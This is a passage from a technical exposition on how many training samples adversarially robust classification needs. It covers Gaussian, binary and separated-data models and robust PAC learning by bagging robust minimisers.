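If the number of samples needed for robust learning grows as √d, multiplying d by 10,000 should multiply it by 100. From the second row to the third, the number the mean classifier needs grows by a factor of 94. The lower bound grows by a factor of only about 60 because of the logarithm. The last column assumes that every coordinate of μ equals 1, but random coordinates give almost the same numbers.

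The constants in the published theorems would suggest that the gap appears only at much higher dimensions. If σ is d^(1/4)/32 and ε is 1/4, the largest values for which the simplified guarantee holds, the simplified lower bound doesn't exceed a single example until d is around 10¹³. These constants come from simplifications in the proofs. The theorems establish how the number of examples needed grows with d, but direct calculation is a better guide to the number itself.

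Another referee of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues objected that the theorems use different error levels, 1% for the mean classifier and nearly 50% for the lower bound. The gap in sample size still holds, because a learner whose robust error is near 50% hasn't reached 1% either, so the lower bound also applies to the 1% target. The objection would matter if the lower bound used the stricter target, since the extra examples might then be needed only for the greater precision.

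Kumano compares standard and robust learning at the same excess error, the amount by which the error exceeds the lowest possible error, and still finds a gap of order √d in the number of samples. The setting is in-context learning, where a pretrained transformer learns a new task from labelled examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Each task is a Gaussian mixture, and an ℓ2 attacker with a radius proportional to √d perturbs the input to be classified but not the examples. To come within a fixed distance of the relevant Bayes error, standard prediction needs one example, whereas robust prediction needs on the order of √d. Kumano also proves that the excess robust error of a suitable transformer falls at least as fast as 1/n. The two results are compatible because the constant in front of 1/n can depend on d.

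### One perturbation that works against every model

The attacker in the lower-bound proof needs the training examples and the input's label, but not the classifier or the true μ. The attacker shifts every input of a class the same way, and the shift works equally well whatever algorithm the learner used. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the transfer of attacks from one neural network to another. In the Gaussian model, classifiers can share a weakness because they learned from the same limited examples, even if their architectures are completely different.

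This explanation covers models trained on the same data. Models trained on separate examples share much less of the noise that the attacker exploits. In the running example, suppose two mean classifiers are each trained on a different single example, and an attacker designs the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.5 for the first. This perturbation lowers the first classifier's score by about 20,300 but the second's by only about 800, and the second classifier's error stays near 0.015%. If attacks transfer well between networks trained on separate data, the networks must share something other than this noise.

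The attack moves every input of a class by the same amount, so it is equivalent to shifting the class means. The lower bound therefore also applies when no attacker reacts to individual inputs but the means shift between training and use by up to ε per coordinate in the worst direction. A learner with too few examples can't guard against this distribution shift either.

The shift can be tiny. With d = 10⁸, σ = 50 and n = 18, it changes a typical coordinate by about 0.08, while the attacker may use up to 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 50. The shift also removes little of the evidence about the label. Someone who knew μ could still classify the shifted inputs almost perfectly, because the average signal along μ falls by less than 1%. The two classes look identical only to a learner whose knowledge of μ comes from those 18 examples. The errors therefore come from the learner's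 poor knowledge of μ, whereas at the threshold radius they come from lost evidence about the label.

### Ways around the bound

With enough examples, even the mean classifier comes close to the robust Bayes error in the running example, so the theorem doesn't imply that robustness is impossible.

The number of examples needed also depends on what the learner knows in advance. In the proof, the coordinates of μ are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. Suppose a learner in the running example knows that all 10,000 coordinate means are equal. It can then add up the coordinates of a single labelled example to find out whether the common mean is positive or negative, and give every coordinate the same weight. With that one example, the resulting classifier has a robust error of 8 × 10⁻²⁴ at ε = 0.5, which is the lowest possible. The mean classifier, which doesn't use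 this knowledge, has a robust error of nearly 100% with the same example.

A bound on the average over μ guarantees that every algorithm performs at least that badly for some μ, but it doesn't show that a particular μ, such as one resembling real data, is among the hard cases. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an algorithm with suitable built-in assumptions could succeed on real images while failing for most other values of μ. The convolutional layers of image networks already contain some assumptions of this kind. Researchers usually prefer to build in few assumptions and learn the rest from data, but Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this preference may make models less robust.

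The lower bound is also proportional to σ², so halving the noise level σ reduces it by a factor of four. If real images have much less noise relative to their signal than the theorem assumes, robust learning could need few or no extra samples. The result also depends on the noise being Gaussian. In a similar model with binary inputs, Schmidt and colleagues find a simple non-linear classifier that learns robustly without extra samples.

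## How the sample cost changes with the distribution, the norm and the radius

The factor of about √d in the previous section applies when an ℓ∞ attacker has a fixed radius and the Gaussian noise grows with the dimension. With another distribution, norm or radius, the factor can be larger or smaller, or robust learning can need no extra samples.

### The exact error of the best learner

In their lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues count only the training sets after which an attacker can make the two classes look identical to the learner. Bhagoji and colleagues also count the errors that remain when the classes still differ but are hard to tell apart, which gives the exact robust error of the best possible learner.

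As before, μ has independent standard normal coordinates, and after n examples the learner in effect faces a Gaussian model whose class mean is its best estimate, μ̂. Averaging the robust Bayes error of that model over the training examples gives, for an ℓ∞ attacker,

lowest average robust error = E[Q(‖(|μ̂| − ε)₊‖₂/σ)]

Each coordinate of μ̂ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance n/(σ² + n). The learner that attains this error moves every coordinate of μ̂ towards zero by ε, stops at zero, and uses the result as its weights. Unlike the mean classifier, it ignores the coordinates that the attacker could erase. (The formula leaves out the learner's remaining uncertainty about μ, which raises the noise variance by a factor of 1 + 1/(σ² + n). That is less than 4% in the running example, and the numbers below include it.)

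Bhagoji and colleagues use different units, with the noise level set to 1 and a variance of 1/m for each coordinate of the mean. Dividing everything by σ converts to these units, so their radius is ε/σ and their m is σ². They write the answer as the probability that a standard normal vector falls in a set S(ρ, ερ/σ), where ρ² = σ²(σ² + n)/n. The first argument represents the random noise in the new input, and the second represents the attacker. S(0, ερ/σ) therefore includes only the cases in which the attacker can merge the classes and corresponds to the bound of Schmidt and colleagues, while S(ρ, 0) has no attacker and corresponds to ordinary classification. The paper's text agrees with these definitions, but a figure caption swaps the two sets.

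The exact formula is far more informative than the older bound at moderate dimensions. With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and a random mean, the older bound gave almost no information. The exact formula shows that the best learner's average error is 43% after one example, 23% after two, 2.9% after four and 0.8% after five. The next table shows how many examples it takes to reach 1% robust error when ε = 0.5 and σ = d^(1/4)/2.

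| d | σ | Older bound for any learner | Best possible learner | Mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5 | no information | 5 | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 50 | 21 | 112 | about 510 |
| 10¹² | 500 | about 1,300 | about 5,300 | about 48,000 |

When σ² is proportional to √d, the earlier theorems put the number of samples needed for robust learning between order ε²√d/ln d and order ε²√d. The exact formula gives the lower order. The best learner needs fewer samples than the upper bound by a logarithmic factor because it can rely on a few large coordinates. At d = 10⁸ and n = 112, only about 1.6% of the coordinates of μ̂ exceed 0.5 in absolute value, and the best learner ignores the others. The mean classifier keeps them, which helps the attacker more than it helps the classifier. The logarithmic reduction depends on the Gaussian prior, under which some coordinates of μ are much larger than others.

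### Getting close to the lowest possible error

A learner might need to do better than a fixed target such as 1% and come close to the robust Bayes error. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar study how fast the excess error can shrink. They express the answer in terms of the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, which is the distance between the class means after the attacker's best fixed shift, scaled by the noise. So r = 2α, and the robust Bayes error is Q(r/2).

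Up to lower-order terms, they find that the best achievable excess error for the hardest distribution with a given r is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

Their upper bound covers every ℓp attacker with p ≥ 1 and any covariance, which the learner doesn't have to know. The learner estimates the covariance Σ̂ and the mean μ̂ from the examples, where μ̂ is now the plain average of the products yᵢxᵢ. It then calculates the attacker's best shift ẑ as if these estimates were exact, and uses the weights Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ). Because the learner has to invert Σ̂, it needs more examples than there are dimensions.

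The mean classifier can fail to reach the robust Bayes error however many examples it gets, because its weights approach μ, which is the best choice only without an attacker. Dan and colleagues show this in a simulation with 50 coordinates, σ = 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. In one case, the first coordinate has mean 0.6 and the other 49 have mean 0.1. By direct calculation, the mean classifier's robust error levels off at 37.2%, while the lowest possible is 30.9%, which a classifier achieves by using only the first coordinate.

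A rate of d/n may seem to imply that robust learning takes about d examples instead of √d. But reaching a small constant error is a much easier goal than coming close to the minimum when the minimum is tiny. In the running example, every coordinate has the same mean, so the mean classifier does approach the robust Bayes error. Once n is well above σ², its robust error is roughly

exp((1 − ε)²d/(2n))

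times the lowest possible. At ε = 0.5, ten examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, but the classifier needs about 1,800 to come within a factor of two of the minimum, 8 × 10⁻²⁴. If d increases and σ grows as d^(1/4), the first number grows as √d and the second as d. The factor e^(−r²/8) reconciles the two results. In this setting r² grows as √d, so the excess error in the formula is already negligible when n is far below d.

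The same factor makes it hard to interpret a comparison of the robust and ordinary rates. For an ℓ2 attacker and σ = 1, Dan and colleagues find that the ratio of robust to ordinary excess error at the same n is about exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). (The general formula in the paper has the sign reversed.) If ‖μ‖₂ = 100, a radius of 0.01 multiplies the excess error by less than 3, but a radius of 50 multiplies it by e³⁷⁵⁰. The robust error can still be tiny when the ratio is this large. With d = 10,000, the mean classifier has a robust error of about 10⁻⁹⁵ at radius 50 after a single typical example.

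### An ℓ2 attacker near the threshold

For an ℓ2 attacker and equal noise in every coordinate, the only thing that matters about a linear classifier is the angle θ between its weights and μ. Its robust error is

Q((‖μ‖₂ cos θ − ε)/σ)

Let σ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = √d. The average of n signed examples is μ plus noise of length about √(d/n). In high dimensions this noise is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the tangent of the angle θ between the average and μ is about 1/√n. With one example, θ is about 45 degrees and the classifier keeps 71% of the signal. At d = 10,000, where the threshold radius is 100, one example gives a robust error of at most 1% for radii up to about 68. Ten examples raise this limit to about 93.

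Closer to the threshold, small errors in the angle become expensive. Suppose the radius grows with the dimension so that ‖μ‖₂ − ε stays constant. The lowest robust error is then also constant. For small angles, θ² is about 1/n and cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

‖μ‖₂ cos θ − ε ≈ (‖μ‖₂ − ε) − √d/(2n)

The imperfect angle thus reduces the margin by about √d/(2n). The margin doesn't grow with d, so the learner needs n of order √d to keep this loss below any fixed amount.

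The table shows the mean classifier's error at d = 10,000 and a radius of 98, where the margin is 2 if μ is known.

| n | Margin left after the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27.3 | practically 100% |
| 10 | −2.65 | 99.6% |
| 25 | 0.06 | 48% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 6.6% |
| 500 | 1.90 | 2.9% |
| μ known | 2 | 2.3% |

On clean data, one example is enough for a negligible error. In a million dimensions, with a radius of 998, the mean classifier needs about 500 examples to match the 15.5% error it reaches here with 50.

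Other algorithms can't avoid this sample requirement, at least on average over means drawn from a Gaussian prior. In the ℓ2 version of Bhagoji and colleagues' exact formula, the attacker's best shift points along μ̂. This shift shrinks the best learner's weights without changing their direction, so the best learner makes the same predictions as the mean classifier. The exception is when the attacker can cancel μ̂ completely, as in the first two rows of the table. A constant answer, which has an error of 50%, is then better.

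Kumano's theorem also applies to the near-threshold case. Under this theorem, a linear transformer, a simplified type whose output is linear in the input to be classified, needs order √d demonstrations (labelled examples in its prompt) for robust prediction but only one for ordinary prediction. The theorem assumes that ‖μ‖₂ is of order √d, and that ‖μ‖₂ − ε and the noise variance in every direction each lie between two positive constants.

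The upper bound in the theorem uses the angle argument, since a linear transformer can compute the mean classifier. For the lower bound, Kumano constructs exponentially many tasks in d by rotating the mean through an angle of order d^(−1/4) in different directions. Mistaking one task for another reduces the margin by about √d times the square of this angle, which is a constant. Each demonstration provides at most order √d of information about which task is correct, and identifying the task takes order d, so the learner needs at least order √d demonstrations. The proof applies to linear transformers of any depth, but not to every learning algorithm. Kumano discloses using AI tools for critical parts of the proofs and reports having checked them all independently.

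For large n, the excess error in the table is about 0.054 · √d/(2n), which shrinks much faster than the minimax rate of order d/n would suggest. The two are compatible because the minimax rate concerns the hardest mean and covariance with a given r, including cases with so much noise that the attacker's radius hardly matters. The proof of the minimax bound compares robust learning with an ordinary problem whose classes have already moved closer together, but the robust learner trains on the original classes. When these are far apart, the learner needs far fewer samples to find the direction of μ, so the bound doesn't hold separately for each noise level.

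The noise level also explains why an ℓ2 attacker seems so much less costly than an ℓ∞ attacker until the radius approaches the threshold. If the radius is a fraction c of ‖μ‖₂ = √d, the mean classifier's signal exceeds the attack once

n > c²σ²/(1 − c²)

At σ = 1, this takes only a few examples unless c is close to 1. But if σ² grows as √d, as in the previous section, the required number also grows as √d at any fixed c. In the running example, where σ = 5, the mean classifier needs 16 examples for 1% robust error against an ℓ2 attacker at half the threshold radius, and 10 against an ℓ∞ attacker at half its own threshold. The number of extra examples needed in this model depends more on the noise and on how close the radius is to the threshold than on the attacker's norm.

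### Binary inputs and thresholding

With binary inputs, the right kind of classifier needs no extra samples to be robust. In the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Class +1 has a fixed pattern of signs, class −1 has the opposite pattern, and each coordinate independently matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ. As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough to learn a linear classifier with a standard error of at most 1%, provided τ is at least a certain constant times d^(−1/4).

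Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so each coordinate matches the pattern 60% of the time. A classifier that uses one signed example yx as its weights has an average score of about 400 on a new input, with a standard deviation of 98. It misclassifies about 0.002% of unperturbed inputs. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, for example from 1 to 0.9. Because the weights are all +1 or −1, these changes can shift the score by 1,000 toward the wrong label, and the attacker fools the classifier on practically every input.

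A linear classifier whose weights equal the true pattern is robust at this radius, because its average score is 2,000 and the attacker can remove only half of that. Finding such weights takes more data, and the mean classifier needs ten examples to reach 1% robust error. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when τ is proportional to d^(−1/4) and ε is a fixed multiple of τ below 3τ, any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier has an average robust error close to 1/2 until n is of order √d/ln d.

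A non-linear first step removes the problem. Before applying the weights, the classifier replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is at least zero and with −1 otherwise. This leaves clean inputs unchanged, and an attacker with a radius below 1 can't move +1 or −1 past zero, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The robust error therefore equals the standard error for every ε below 1, which is 0.002% for the classifier learned from one example. No linear classifier can match this, even one built from the true pattern, because the attacker can cancel its average score once ε reaches 2τ, which is 0.2 here.

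Thresholding works because the inputs leave a wide empty interval around zero, which Gaussian inputs do not. In the running example, a classifier that thresholds each coordinate and uses the signs of one signed example as its weights has an average score of about 250. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can flip the roughly 4% of coordinates that lie within ε of zero on the side that raises the score, which lowers the score by about 780.

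Schmidt and colleagues designed the Bernoulli model to resemble the handwritten digits of MNIST, in which many pixels are almost fully black or white. In their 2018 experiments, adding a thresholding layer to a network considerably reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. Two distributions can be equally easy to learn without an attacker but require very different amounts of data for robustness. The amount can also depend on whether the learner uses a suitable type of classifier.

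### Classes that don't overlap

In the Gaussian model the classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study the case where some linear classifier has a robust error of exactly zero. They find that the number of additional samples needed for robust learning, compared with standard learning, can be even larger in this case.

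The number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy depends on the aspect ratio ρ, which is the ℓ2 diameter of the data divided by the ℓ2 distance from the best linear boundary to the nearest input. The max-margin classifier, which maximises this distance, has an expected ordinary error of order ρ²/n after training on n examples, whatever the dimension d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any ρ above 20 and any ℓp attacker with p > 1, there are distributions with an aspect ratio of at most ρ on which the expected robust error is at least order d/n. For a fixed ρ and a target error η, ordinary learning therefore takes order 1/η examples, while robust learning can take order d/η. The theorem is stated for every learning algorithm, but the proof considers only algorithms that output a linear classifier. The bound can also hold only when n is large enough to keep it below 1.

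The construction consists of d parallel line segments. The lower part of each segment belongs to class −1 and the upper part to class +1, with a gap between them. A single flat boundary passes through the middle of every gap, and the gaps are just wide enough to keep it at least ε from every input. A linear classifier must use exactly this boundary to be robust everywhere.

A learner can locate the middle of a gap only from examples close to the gap's ends. With n examples spread over d segments, each segment gets about n/d, which leaves roughly d/n of the segment's length uncertain. If the learner misplaces the boundary by that much, an attacker can push a similar share of the inputs across it. The misplacement causes no errors on clean data, because any boundary that passes through all the gaps classifies every input correctly.

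The extra samples are needed here for a different reason than in the minimax results for Gaussian data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues restate the excess robust error found by Dan and colleagues as roughly the lowest possible robust error times d/n. If the lowest possible error is zero, this expression gives no lower bound. If the Gaussian classes are instead just far enough apart that a sample of n inputs looks separated, the lowest possible robust error is about 1/n, and the bound is only d/n², much weaker than d/n.

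The number of samples needed falls again if the classes are further apart than the attacker's radius requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a version of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects a linear classifier one mistake at a time. For each training example, their version finds the worst allowed perturbation and, if the current classifier gets it wrong, adds the perturbed input multiplied by its label to the weights. Their error bound uses enlarged classes, each of which includes every point an attacker can reach from the original class. If some linear boundary is at least an ℓ2 distance γ from both enlarged classes, the expected robust error is at most of order D²/(γ²n), where D is the ℓ2 diameter of the two enlarged classes together.

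Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this bound as independent of the dimension d, which doesn't appear in it explicitly. For an ℓ2 attacker, enlarging the classes increases D by at most 2ε. But an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has an ℓ2 diameter of 2ε√d, so D is at least that large for an ℓ∞ attacker. The bound then stays independent of d only if the spare margin γ also grows as √d.

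## Sample complexity when nothing is assumed about the distribution

All the sample counts so far are for particular distributions. Learning theorists more often study how many examples are enough for every distribution, a setting called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner receives a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and n examples from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must output a classifier whose error is within η of the lowest error in the class. The required n may depend on the class and on η, but not on the distribution.

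In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension V, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers through the origin, V = d. In the realisable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors, order V/η examples are necessary and sufficient. The general case, called agnostic, takes order V/η². It needs more examples because every classifier may make errors, and it takes many examples to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 21%, whereas a single mistake proves that a classifier isn't perfect.

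Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked the same question for robust error. Their attacker can replace an input x with any member of a set U(x) that the learner knows. U(x) can be any set, such as a ball around x. The realisable case now means that some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

### Why minimising the robust training error can fail

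An obvious method is to use a robust minimiser, which chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates this. A robust minimiser is a proper learner, because its output always belongs to the class. The usual justification for this method is uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, the robust training error is close to the true robust error for every classifier in the class at once.

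Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) take this approach in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels, and a larger value allows a larger gap between training error and true error. For linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and inputs of length ρ, it is about ρ/√n without an attacker. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers each score by ε‖w‖₁, which can be as large as ε√d. This can add a term of order ε√d/√n to the complexity. If the inputs keep a fixed length as d grows, the bound is worse by a factor of order √d. The extra term is small in the running example, where ρ is about 510 and ε√d is 50. Limiting ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂ removes the dimension factor.

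For some classes, uniform convergence fails altogether. One example uses 300 inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at 100 points, which lie in the perturbation sets of 100 different inputs. The class has one classifier for each choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point. The VC dimension of the class is therefore at most 1, because labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 only at the first.

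Suppose the data consist of 200 of these inputs, chosen at random, all equally likely and all labelled +1. The classifier whose flaws are at the other 100 inputs has a robust error of zero. A learner with 100 examples sees about 79 different inputs and can avoid flaws there. That leaves 221 inputs, of which 121 belong to the data. A proper learner must choose a classifier with 100 flaws among these 221 inputs, without knowing which of them belong to the data. On average, the flaws fall on about 55 of the 200 inputs in the data, so the robust error is about 27%.

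Montasser and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that for every sample size n, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 for which every proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some realisable distribution. They then join the classes for all n into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

An improper learner can solve the problem easily by always predicting +1, a rule that has no robust errors but isn't in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class gives this rule, because at most one of them predicts −1 at any point.

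Linear classifiers don't have this problem when the attack is bounded in norm. A linear classifier resists every attack on an example (x, y) when w·(yx) − ε‖w‖∗ > 0. This condition is linear in the vector (yx, −1), with weights (w, ε‖w‖∗), so the sets of examples on which linear classifiers make robust errors have a VC dimension of at most d + 1. Montasser and colleagues point out that the robust minimiser works whenever this dimension is finite, with a sample size proportional to it. A proper linear learner can therefore learn from order d examples.

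For general classes, Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds whenever V is finite. Their learner uses boosting, which trains a sequence of classifiers that concentrate on earlier mistakes and then takes a vote. At a fixed target error, their bound on the number of examples is about V·V*, up to logarithmic factors. Here V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which suitable inputs produce every combination of answers. The bound depends on V* because the vote has to be right at every perturbation of an input at once, and the number of classifiers needed to guarantee this grows with V*. For linear classifiers, V* equals V, but for some classes it is 2^(V+1) − 1, which makes the bound exponential in V.

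### Bagging robust minimisers

Two preprints remove the factor V*. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proves that order V/η examples are enough in the realisable case. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) gives a different proof of the same result and shows that order V/η² examples are enough in the agnostic case. Both rates hold for every perturbation set and match those of ordinary learning up to a constant. No learner can improve on them in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

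Both methods are forms of bagging, which trains the same algorithm on many random subsamples and takes a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri call theirs binomial bagging. It keeps or drops each of the n training examples with a fair coin flip, which gives 2ⁿ equally likely subsets, and runs the robust minimiser on every subset. It then classifies each input by a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

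A vote helps because different robust minimisers can fail on different inputs. An attacker can target the weak point of a single classifier, but to defeat the vote, the attacker needs one perturbed input that fools at least half of the classifiers. Montasser proves that for most examples, no single perturbation fools more than a small share of the robust minimisers trained on random samples.

### The counting proof

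Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realisable case assumes that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the sample. For each example i, they train the vote on the other examples and check whether an attacker can make it mislabel example i. Let q be the number of examples for which the attacker succeeds. They show that q is at most 60V, however large n is. A new example is statistically no different from the training examples, so the average robust error after n examples is at most 60V/(n + 1).

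Each of the q failures has a perturbed input zᵢ that the vote mislabels. If a subset includes example i, its classifier is right at zᵢ, because it makes no robust errors on its training examples. Among the subsets that leave out example i, at least half produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ, since otherwise the vote would be right there. Half of all subsets leave out example i, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ.

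Averaged over all subsets, the classifiers are therefore wrong at at least q/4 of the points zᵢ. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q points, at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more.

The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of errors are possible. On q fixed points with q larger than V, the class can produce at most (eq/V)^V patterns of right and wrong answers, by a standard result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/V)^V) of all subsets. But every subset that produces this pattern leaves out all the examples where the pattern has an error, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do that. Hence

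2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60V.

For example, suppose V = 1 and q = 60. A class of VC dimension 1 can produce at most 61 patterns on 60 points, so at least one subset in 976 would have to produce the same pattern with at least 12 errors. But only one subset in 4,096 leaves out a given set of 12 examples, so q can't be 60.

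This argument uses only the fact that training on an example makes the classifier correct on all of that example's perturbations, so it doesn't depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. Once the points zᵢ are fixed, the rest is an ordinary count over a finite set of points.

This bounds the error averaged over training samples. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority vote of the results.

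In the agnostic case, a classifier may have robust errors on its own training examples, and a simple majority vote is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep the share of classifiers that vote for each label. They average these shares over different values of t, using about two-thirds of the data, and use the rest to choose the share of votes that a label needs to win. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the resulting robust error is at most

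R* + C(√(R*V/n) + V/n)

for a constant C and a fixed probability of failure. When R* is close to zero, the square root is small and the realisable rate V/n returns. Montasser also has an agnostic bound, but it is larger by a factor that grows as log n.

Hanneke and Shaeiri say they had their results before Montasser's preprint appeared, so the realisable rate has two separate proofs. The agnostic rate without extra logarithms depends on a single preprint, which uses a lemma from another 2026 preprint. Hanneke and Shaeiri disclose that their main technical ideas came out of a long exchange with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and take full responsibility for the content. Montasser also used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several ideas and proofs.

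### The number of calls to the robust minimiser

Training on all 2ⁿ subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection is enough. The number needed depends on V*, because the sampled vote must be close to the full vote at every input an attacker might choose. Montasser's method calls the robust minimiser order V* times in the realisable case, and the calls can run in parallel. The 2019 boosting method needed up to order n^V calls. The sampled version of binomial bagging also uses order V* calls, plus a term that grows as log n, but it repeats them for each value of t.

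Montasser proves that the dependence on V* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only by calling a robust minimiser. For every V, he constructs classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes V* − 1 calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. At V = 10, 2,046 calls are not enough. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers gives the best possible rate.

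The hard classes contain so many classifiers that the calls are unlikely to return the perfect one. If the learner has fewer than V* classifiers, there are pairs of inputs that the perfect classifier labels differently, but each of the learner's classifiers gives both inputs the same label. The learner therefore can't tell which input is +1, and the attacker can turn new examples into such inputs.

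These classes are artificial. For linear classifiers, V* equals V, so order d calls are enough, and by the argument above a single call is enough against a norm-bounded attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri also identify classes for which a proper learner can use binomial bagging. They require that, for any collection of classifiers, some single member of the class matches the collection's majority vote at every point where fewer than a share 1/k of the collection disagrees with that vote. Order kV log k/η examples are then enough. The class with 100 flaws per classifier violates this condition unless k is enormous, because in a vote of many different classifiers at most one disagrees with the majority at any point, yet every member of the class disagrees with the vote somewhere.

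For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates the robust minimiser, and it often gives a much lower robust error on the training data than on new data. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks could reduce this gap, but neither preprint includes an experiment. The theorems would guarantee little for large networks, whose VC dimension usually far exceeds the number of training examples.

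### Why Gaussian data can still cost more

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning requires no additional examples when one assumes nothing about the distribution. Yet Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning in the Gaussian model can take about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Both results can be true because the PAC theorem compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest for ordinary learning, while Schmidt and colleagues compare the two tasks on the same Gaussian data.

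The hardest distributions require many examples even without an attacker. Suppose the inputs are the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes. A linear classifier can label them in any way, so the label of one reveals nothing about the others. Let one input have probability 1 − 4η and the others share the remaining 4η equally, and choose the labels at random. A learner can only guess on the inputs it hasn't seen, so it needs to see about half of the rare ones to bring its average error down to η. With d = 10,000 and η = 1%, this takes about 173,000 examples.

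The Gaussian model is far easier, because every example provides some information about every new input. In the running example, which has the same d, ten examples are enough for a robust error of 1% at ε = 0.5. The realisable bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri, 60V/(n + 1), would require about 60 million. (The Gaussian classes overlap, so the realisable case doesn't strictly apply. But the best linear classifier has a robust error of only 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none of its errors.)

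The table compares how the number of examples grows for linear classifiers on three kinds of data.

| Data | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution for each task, realisable case | order d/η | order d/η |
| Gaussian model, σ proportional to d^(1/4), fixed ℓ∞ radius, 1% error | 1 | order √d, up to a logarithm |
| Separated line segments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues | order 1/η | order d/η |

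An attacker can therefore make an easy distribution much harder to learn, but no harder than the hardest distributions are for ordinary learning. Robust learning on the line segments needs as many samples as the PAC theorem allows, while on Gaussian data it needs far fewer.

In the agnostic case, too, Gaussian data can be easier to learn from than the worst case. When the lowest robust error is a fixed positive number, the general bound on the error above that minimum shrinks at a rate of √(d/n), while the excess error of Dan, Wei and Ravikumar's Gaussian learner shrinks at a rate of d/n.

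As Montasser and colleagues note, results for specific distributions are harder to classify, because uniform convergence isn't always necessary and minimising the training error isn't always optimal. The VC dimension alone can't predict how many extra samples robustness requires on a particular dataset, which could behave like either the Gaussian clouds or the line segments.

### Comparing with a stronger attacker or ignoring rare perturbations

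Before the 2026 results, researchers had looked for weaker goals that need fewer examples. In tolerant robust learning, the attacker has radius ε, but the learner only has to match the best classifier in the class against a stronger attacker with radius (1 + γ)ε. According to Montasser, the best earlier bound was of order V(log V + d log(1 + 1/γ))/η, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the term in brackets is over 20,000. His theorem removes this term in the realisable case, without requiring tolerance. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 proof that, even with tolerance, fully proper learners can fail at VC dimension 1.

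Tolerance can also make the target much easier than it appears. In the running example, the lowest robust error at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9 is 2.3%. With a tolerance of γ = 0.1, the learner is instead compared with the lowest robust error at radius 0.99, which is 42.1%. It could therefore meet the target with a robust error at radius 0.9 about 18 times the lowest possible.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ignore rare perturbations instead. They draw allowed perturbations at random from a chosen distribution, such as the uniform one, and count an input as an error only if more than a given share of them fool the classifier. They report that for some problems this goal takes as many examples as ordinary learning, while robust learning against the worst perturbation can take arbitrarily many. They compare only learners that choose from a given class, so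 their result doesn't conflict with the success of improper learners.

Under this definition, robust learning in the Gaussian model also needs almost no extra samples. In the running example, the mean classifier learned from one sample has an average signal of 10,000, and a perturbation drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 typically changes its score by about 150. If an input counts as an error only when more than 1% of perturbations fool the classifier, the error rate is about 0.008%, close to the standard error of 0.004%. An attacker who knows the weights can still fool the same classifier on nearly every input.

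## Limits set by computation and by the training method

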